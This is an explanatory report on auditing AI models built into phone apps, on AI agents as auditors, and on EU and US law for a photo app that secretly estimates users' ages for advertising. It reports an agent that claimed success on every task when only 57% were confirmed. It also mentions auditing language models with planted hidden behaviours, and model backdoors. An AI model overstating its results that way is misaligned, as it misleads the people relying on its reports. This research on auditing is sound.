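Auditing platform models saves the most work, because an audit of a model like Gemini Nano on Android would be relevant to every app that uses it. Apple also reuses models between devices. Of the 100 compiled models that Agyemang and colleagues found in Apple TV software, 84 exactly matched a model on another Apple device or had the same descriptive data as one.

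Auditors still need to check how each app uses a shared model. If ten diary apps used the same mood estimator, one audit could establish how often it misjudged people with dark skin, but auditors would have to check all ten apps to find out whether any of them sold the mood scores to advertisers.

Sharing also means that one missed flaw can affect every app that uses the model. Suppose auditors miss a serious flaw 5% of the time. If 1,000 apps each used a different flawed model, auditors would miss the flaw in about 50 of them. If all 1,000 used the same flawed model, there would be a 5% chance that auditors missed the flaw in every app. The average number of misses is 50 in both cases, but missing the flaw in the shared model would leave 20 times that many apps exposed.

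Agyemang and colleagues found small examples of this in Apple's models. Invisible changes to the text changed the Indian English filter's label on 13 of 20 messages, and the iPhone, iPad and test-device copies all failed on the same ones. A hand-gesture model crashed any program that loaded it, whether on an iPad, a virtual iPhone or a Mac.

On balance, auditors still benefit when apps share a model. A model that runs on hundreds of millions of phones justifies a far more thorough audit than any single app would get, and several teams can examine it independently. Platform models are also easier to repair, because Apple or Google can replace a flawed one everywhere. When developers have bundled a flawed public model with their apps, each developer has to notice the problem and release an update, and some will have abandoned their apps.

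### Could AI agents do the auditing?

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools, might take over some of the slow work. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era*, an October 2026 survey, describes them as promising, partly because an agent could reuse what it learned from one app when examining a similar one. But most of the successes it cites are from outside mobile apps.

In one of the few tests on phone apps, *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis*, Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues (2026) had an agent read an app's code and trace whether private data, such as the user's location, could leak. On a standard collection of 190 small test programs, the agent using Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, found 95% of the known leaks, and 96% of its reports were correct. FlowDroid, a widely used conventional tool, found 42% of the leaks, and 83% of its reports were correct. The test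 programs are public, so Gemini may have been trained on them.

In five real apps, the agent reported 17 leaks that FlowDroid had missed, and two experts confirmed 16 of them by hand. The agent missed several others that FlowDroid had found, so Miazzo and colleagues suggest using both tools.

This ability would be useful for auditing models, because an agent that can follow a user's location through an app might also follow a mood score to an advertising server. The agent found every leak in the test programs that used native code, which is also where TikTok's vision models ran. But it scored zero on programs that load more code while running, a technique a dishonest developer might use. Miazzo and colleagues also studied only the apps' code, so the agent did not have to work out what a model computes.

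Using AI agents to explore apps costs little for a few apps but a lot for a whole store. *CovAgent* (2026) used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to work out how to open screens that automated tests often fail to reach. This matters for auditing models because Sun and colleagues often couldn't reach the AI feature they wanted to test. The agents cost $328.45 for 842 screens in 27 apps, or about $12 an app. At that rate, covering Apple's 378,000 weekly submissions would cost about $4.6 million a week. Apple could afford that, but a university couldn't, and the estimate covers only reaching the screens, not examining the models.

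Someone also has to check the agents' work. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), the best agent design succeeded on 79% of tasks on average, ranging from 54% to 94% depending on the language model it used. A simpler design using DeepSeek-V3.2 reported success on every task, but manual checks confirmed only 57%. An app store that relied on such an agent's reports would count many apps as audited when they had not been.

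Agents have also audited models directly, as in the AuditBench tests of language models with planted behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent's success depended heavily on how they had planted the behavior. It did better on models trained on invented documents than on models trained on demonstrations of the behavior.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed the behavior they were supposed to have. To pass, a model had to show the behavior in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to bring it out, and much more often than an ordinary model did. An agent that finds nothing in one of the other six may not have failed, because there may have been little to find. The paper's method, which retrains a small part of the model, worked on all seven that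 passed, but an auditor can't easily retrain a model from a phone app.

None of these studies tested whether an agent could work out what a model from a phone app was for. Most used small or older AI models, so newer agents would probably do better. TikTok 32.1.5 and Instagram 309.1 would make a good first test if they still run, because researchers already know much of what the models in them do. But those results are public, so the agent might just remember them. A fairer test would use an app that researchers have studied but not yet written about.

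## Who is responsible for what an embedded model does?

Apple holds developers responsible for everything in their apps, including advertising networks, analytics services and software kits from other companies. If developers try to trick its reviewers, Apple removes their apps and expels them from its developer program. The rule is simple and gives Apple a clear party to penalize, but it can make a developer answer for a model that it didn't train, can't inspect and may never have tested. The rule is also only an agreement between Apple and the developer, so the law determines what each of them owes users.

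### A photo app that guesses ages

Suppose a small company publishes a photo app that smooths skin and brightens eyes using a vendor's kit, a package of ready-made code. A week after someone installs the app, the kit downloads a model that also estimates the user's age from every selfie, and uses the estimate to choose advertisements. The estimate never leaves the phone, and nobody tells the user about it.

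TikTok's age estimates are the closest real case, but TikTok's parent company made both the app and the AI library. When a separate vendor supplies the library, it is much harder to tell which company did what.

The developer knows what it ordered and what the kit is documented to do. It could monitor its app for unexpected analysis, but a small company probably lacks the skills, and this model arrives after the final test. The developer still has a lot of control, because it can remove the kit or refuse to buy it unless the vendor lists everything its models infer about users.

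The vendor knows far more, since it chose the training data and the outputs, and it can change the model in every app that uses the kit within a day. It has a contract with the developer but usually none with the user. Apple requires the makers of some popular kits to include a signed file declaring what data they collect. But Apple doesn't count data that stays on the phone as collected, so the age estimate wouldn't appear in that file.

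A store can see which apps contain the same kit and order developers to remove it, as Apple and Google did in December 2020 with a location-tracking kit from the data company X-Mode. A store can also block the data a model needs. Google's *Developer Program Policy* (2025) bars personal-loan apps from accessing users' photos and contacts, so a hidden model in such an app would have no photo library to analyze. This is an easy and underrated way to control models, because Google doesn't have to understand the model to do it.

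On most phones, the maker of the operating system also runs the main app store, but its operating system role gives it different tools: control over camera permissions, indicators and logs. It would notice the photo app's model only as processor use, as with TikTok's vision models.

Regulators start with the least information but have the most power to demand it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, lets the European Commission's AI Office inspect companies' premises, appoint independent auditors and order companies to give it access to their AI systems. If a company resists, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

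These powers cover AI systems that are part of a very large online platform, such as TikTok, and systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The photo app is neither, so a national authority would be responsible for it. The AI Office also needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before it opens an investigation, and somebody usually has to supply them.

### Europe's revised timetable

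The July 2026 amendments postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, so older summaries often give the wrong dates. The table also includes the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software.

| Applies from | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models | A language model in a phone or browser |
| August 2, 2026 | Duty to tell people about emotion recognition and sorting by age or gender | The photo app |
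| September 11, 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | An app whose model attackers have replaced |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent | "Nudify" apps |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including emotion recognition | The diary app |
| December 11, 2027 | Most other duties in the Cyber Resilience Act | Most commercial apps |
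| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | The melanoma checker |

The EU ban that takes effect on December 2, 2026 covers apps designed to make nude images. It also covers any AI system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical changes, if its provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Many of the 109 face-swap apps that produced nudes in this year's tests could therefore become illegal in the EU, whether their models run on servers or phones.

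The high-risk rules have a large exemption for older systems. If a system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, they cover it only after a significant change to its design. The diary app could therefore keep guessing moods after December 2027 without meeting the rules. It is unsettled whether downloading a new model would count as a significant design change. If it doesn't, developers could replace the most important part of the system and keep the exemption.

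### Does anyone have to tell the user?

Article 50(3) of the AI Act fits the photo app well. It requires companies to tell people when they use AI to recognize their emotions or categorize them from biometric data, such as a picture of a face. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gives age and gender classification as examples of such categorization. *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives a similar example of software that assigns a face to an age group.

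Under the AI Act, the user must get clear notice no later than the first time the system analyzes them. For a computer game that detects players' emotions, the Commission suggests a pop-up before the game starts. A sentence deep in a privacy policy would probably not be enough. But the notice doesn't have to explain why the company analyzes the user, so "This app estimates your age" would satisfy the Act without mentioning advertisements.

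The better-known parts of Article 50 don't help here. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI doesn't cover systems that work only in the background. The duty to mark AI-generated content doesn't cover short sequences of numbers, such as an age.

#### The developer or the vendor?

The duty to inform users falls on the "deployer", the company that uses the system under its authority. The Commission says that using a system under one's authority means taking responsibility for the decision to use it and for how it is used, and doesn't necessarily require technical control. A company would therefore struggle to argue that running the model on a user's phone makes the user the deployer.

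If the developer turned on age-based advertising in the kit's settings, the developer is the deployer. If the vendor added the age estimate without telling anyone, the developer can plausibly say that it never decided to use such a system, and the vendor would be the better candidate for deployer. The law is unsettled when both made part of the decision, for example if the developer switched on "smart ads" without asking how they worked.

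Either company might also invoke an exception. The AI Act doesn't count a system as biometric categorization if the sorting is only a side feature of another commercial service and is strictly necessary for technical reasons. The Act's introduction mentions face filters on social networks as a possible example. The exception could be a good defense if the photo app needed the user's age to smooth skin properly, but it seems hopeless if the app used the age to choose advertisements. TikTok's case would be harder to decide, because its estimates passed through the code for face filters, but the model also ran when no filter was on.

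#### What the AI Act leaves out

The photo app probably isn't high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limits that label to biometric categorization by characteristics that EU privacy law specially protects, such as ethnicity or religion. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the draft therefore leaves out age and gender, even when a company uses them for personalized advertising.

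This affects what suppliers have to disclose. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. The July 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule, but no company can be fined before December 2027, when the first high-risk rules take effect. Even then, the rule won't cover the photo app, so the AI Act doesn't require the vendor to tell the developer about the age estimate, although the vendor knows the most about the model and users are likely to blame the developer.

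Makers of general-purpose models have a broader duty to document them for companies that build on them. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and training it took more than 10²³ calculations. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model is:

6 × number of weights × number of text pieces in the training data

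Training a model with 3 billion weights on 10 trillion pieces of text would take about 1.8 × 10²³ calculations, and the model would qualify. A small age estimator would not qualify, regardless of how many phones it was installed on.

The definition of biometric data also leads to some odd results. The Commission's draft says that software that tracks a person by their red scarf isn't using biometric data, because it recognizes the scarf. By that reasoning, Instagram's "khimar" label might fall outside the rules, even though it could reveal a woman's religion. The diary app is covered because it reads moods from selfies, but it probably wouldn't be if it inferred the same moods from the diary's text.

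### When is a hidden model a security problem?

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must report some security problems within 24 hours, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the rule also covers products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. The 24 hours start when the manufacturer learns of the problem, even if it learns from a customer's complaint or a news report.

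However, the duty covers only severe incidents affecting the product's security and vulnerabilities that a malicious actor has exploited without the system owner's permission. An age estimator that works as its maker intended is neither, so a company that learned from others that its app secretly estimates ages would not have to report it under this duty.

A planted backdoor is a harder case. According to the law firm Freshfields, severe incidents include those that could lead to malicious code running on a user's system, but as with Apple's download rule, it is unclear whether a model counts as code. If a backdoor let fraudsters past a bank's liveness detector, the bank would probably have to report it anyway, because it would affect the app's ability to protect important data. A backdoor that made a landmark app mislabel churches might not count as a severe incident.

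From December 2027, manufacturers must also keep a list of at least the main software components in each product, take care when choosing other companies' components, and deal with vulnerabilities throughout the support period. The photo app's list would include the vendor's kit but might not include the model the kit downloads, because the Act defines software as computer code. Authorities can ask to see the list, but companies don't have to publish it, so it won't help most outside auditors.

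### Privacy law and the downloaded file

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) partly fills the gap in the AI Act. It requires companies to tell people what they do with their personal data and why, so someone would have to mention the advertisements.

The GDPR puts this duty on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process the data. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that an organization can be a controller without having access to the data. Keeping the age estimate on the phone therefore may not exempt a company from the law.

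A 2019 ruling by the same court involved facts even closer to those of the photo app. Fashion ID, a German clothing retailer, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held that Fashion ID shared responsibility for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it later. A developer that puts a vendor's kit in its app is in a similar position. But Facebook received the data in that case, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to cover a vendor whose model runs only on the device.

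Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive also requires companies to get informed consent before they store information on someone's device or access information already there. They don't need consent if the storage or access is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested.

This rule is the natural legal basis for Hanff's complaint about Chrome, which stored 4 GB on his computer without asking. Google could answer that the model powers scam detection, but nobody was using the keyboard or mouse during Hanff's test, so it is hard to say what service he had explicitly requested. A very strict reading of the rule, though, might require browsers to ask before every update, which few people want. It is unsettled whether a model for a security feature that is on by default is strictly necessary.

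The rule applies regardless of file size, so it would cover the photo app's model even if it took up only 2 MB. It would also apply before the model had analyzed any faces. The vendor and developer would have a better defense if the same model both smoothed skin and estimated ages, because the user asked for the smoothing.

National authorities enforce the storage rule, and some impose large fines. In September 2025, France's data-protection authority fined Google €325 million, partly for setting advertising cookies without valid consent.

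### The same app in the United States

The US has no federal law that specifically requires an app to disclose an age estimate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a lot depends on what the companies told users. If the company behind the photo app promised not to analyze faces, the FTC would have a strong case. If the company said nothing, the FTC would have to show that failing to disclose the age estimate misled people about something important to them, or that the practice caused substantial harm they couldn't reasonably avoid.

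The FTC has acted in two similar cases. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which it accused of misleading users of its photo app about face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos. In 2024 the FTC settled with X-Mode, the maker of the location kit that Apple and Google had removed. That case shows that the FTC can pursue a supplier as well as an app developer. But in both cases the company had received people's data. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless the company has broken a more specific rule.

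One such rule protects the privacy of children under 13, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. It mainly covers personal information that a company collects online, so an age estimate made on the device might not count. But if an app collects other data and estimates that a user is nine, the company may find it hard to claim it didn't know the app had child users.

State law could be more expensive. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless. But in 2022 an Illinois appeals court rejected a case about Apple's Face ID and fingerprint recognition because the data stayed on users' devices, under their control. A lawyer for the photo app's users could reply that people choose to turn on Face ID, but these users never chose the age estimate.

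Another obstacle is a federal appeals court's 2024 ruling that the Illinois law only covers scans that can identify a person. An age estimate alone can't, so users might have to show that the model also creates a more detailed map of the face while estimating age.

### Who could find out, and who would pay

| Party | Duty to tell the user in the EU | Chance of detecting the age estimate |
|---|---|---|
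| Developer | Yes, if it chose to use the estimate; unsettled if it only included the kit | Low, unless it monitors the app after the download |
| Vendor | Probably, if it decided how to use the estimate | Already knows |
| Store | None for this app | Low during review; better if it compares apps that share the kit |
| Platform maker | None for this app | Low, because the app uses its own model |
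| Regulator | None | Low until someone complains; good once it can demand the model |

A university team would probably have the best chance of finding the estimate without the vendor's help, but it would have to pick this app out of millions.

Breaking the AI Act's disclosure rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. If the developer earned €2 million a year, it would risk at most €60,000, while a vendor with €1 billion in turnover would risk up to €30 million. The GDPR's limits are higher, at €20 million or 4%. Apple could also remove the app within hours, which might hurt a small developer more than any fine.

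Fines don't compensate users, but from December 9, 2026, new EU liability rules will treat software as a product and let people injured by a defect claim damages, including from the supplier of a defective component. Someone whose melanoma checker missed a cancer might have a claim, but the photo app's users wouldn't, because a secret age estimate doesn't injure them, destroy their data or damage their property.

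### What the law lets researchers do

Stores and regulators are unlikely to find the age estimate themselves, so it matters whether outsiders may look for it. Apple's standard license for apps forbids users to reverse-engineer them, except where the law overrides the ban, and many developers' own terms are similar. The threat of a lawsuit can stop research even if the company never sues. In 2021 the German research group AlgorithmWatch shut down an Instagram study based on volunteers' data after Facebook told the group that the project broke Facebook's terms.

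Under EU law, anyone entitled to use a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it, and a contract can't take that right away. This gives some protection to researchers who watch an app as it runs. The right to translate a program's code back into readable form is much narrower and mainly exists to make programs work together. It is unsettled whether a model's weights count as part of the program.

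US copyright law prohibits breaking a technical lock, such as encryption, to access a protected work. An exemption, in force until October 2027, allows people to do this for good-faith security research on devices they have lawfully obtained. It would cover a researcher who decrypted a model to look for an exploitable backdoor. It probably wouldn't cover a researcher who decrypted it to find out whether it estimates users' ages, or does so less accurately for Black teenagers, because neither is a security flaw.

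In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a similar exemption for research into bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI. It concluded that researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control over online accounts, not from the ban on breaking digital locks. That reasoning made sense for chatbots on a company's servers, but it fits on-device models badly because the encrypted file is on the researcher's own phone and the lock is what stops them from reading it. Researchers who study phone apps therefore have a better argument for an exemption than generative AI researchers had in 2024.

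The security exemption doesn't cancel a contract or let researchers distribute tools for breaking digital locks. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

#### Data access and bug bounties

Since October 2025, approved researchers who study risks to society have been able to request internal data from very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. TikTok, Instagram, Apple's App Store and Google Play all qualify. The photo app is far too small to qualify, but a researcher could ask Apple for data about how it reviews apps with AI models. A company can't hand over an age estimate that never left the user's phone, so the law is least useful for studying model behavior that leaves no data outside the device.

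The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act may help companies find errors that affect some groups more than others. Under strict conditions, providers and deployers can now use sensitive data such as ethnicity to test many more kinds of AI system for bias. The new permission doesn't require companies to run these tests, and it doesn't mention independent researchers, who have to rely on other exceptions in privacy law.

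Many companies pay researchers who report security flaws, and some promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules. These promises, known as safe harbors, tend to cover only security testing of the company's own products. Apple turned down the reports from Agyemang and colleagues because the problems didn't cross a security boundary, and an undisclosed age estimate wouldn't cross one either. The photo app's developer could promise not to sue, but it couldn't make that promise for the vendor. A useful safe harbor would have to cover studies of bias and undisclosed analysis, and include a promise from the makers of the kits.

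### Where should the main duty lie?

The best argument for making developers responsible is that they decide what goes into their apps. The photo app's developer chose the kit, makes money from it and can remove it. If the law excused developers who didn't know what a kit did, it would discourage them from finding out.

But developers can't disclose what they don't know. The researchers who studied TikTok and Instagram point out in Communications of the ACM that developers already struggle to fill in ordinary privacy labels, and they expect the same trouble with AI labels. A frightened developer could protect itself with a label as vague as "uses on-device AI."

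App stores are strong candidates for responsibility because they see the whole market. Apple could examine the vendor's kit once and apply the result to every app that includes it, while each developer would have to repeat the work. Apple could also act long before a regulator finished an investigation, as the removal of X-Mode's kit showed.

Apart from the number of apps, the main objection is that this would give Apple and Google even more power over their competitors. Both companies make their own AI models. If they could reject any model they found hard to inspect, developers would have a strong incentive to use Apple's or Google's instead. An independent appeals body would reduce this risk, but someone would have to create it and give it the expertise to overrule a store.

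Only platform makers can build certain tools for everyone, such as an audit mode that apps can't detect or an indicator for face analysis. An individual developer can't add these to Android, and a regulator can only order someone else to. But to detect every model inside every app, the phone would have to monitor far more of what its owner does. Many people would reasonably find that more intrusive than the age estimate.

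The photo app example suggests that lawmakers should start with the vendor, which has the lightest obligations under current rules. If the vendor had to list what its models infer about people, and update the list before releasing a new model, an honest developer could accurately inform its users with almost no extra work. The developer should still have to pass that information on. A dishonest vendor could still leave the age estimate off the list, so app stores would need to keep copies of the models, and researchers would need permission to check them.
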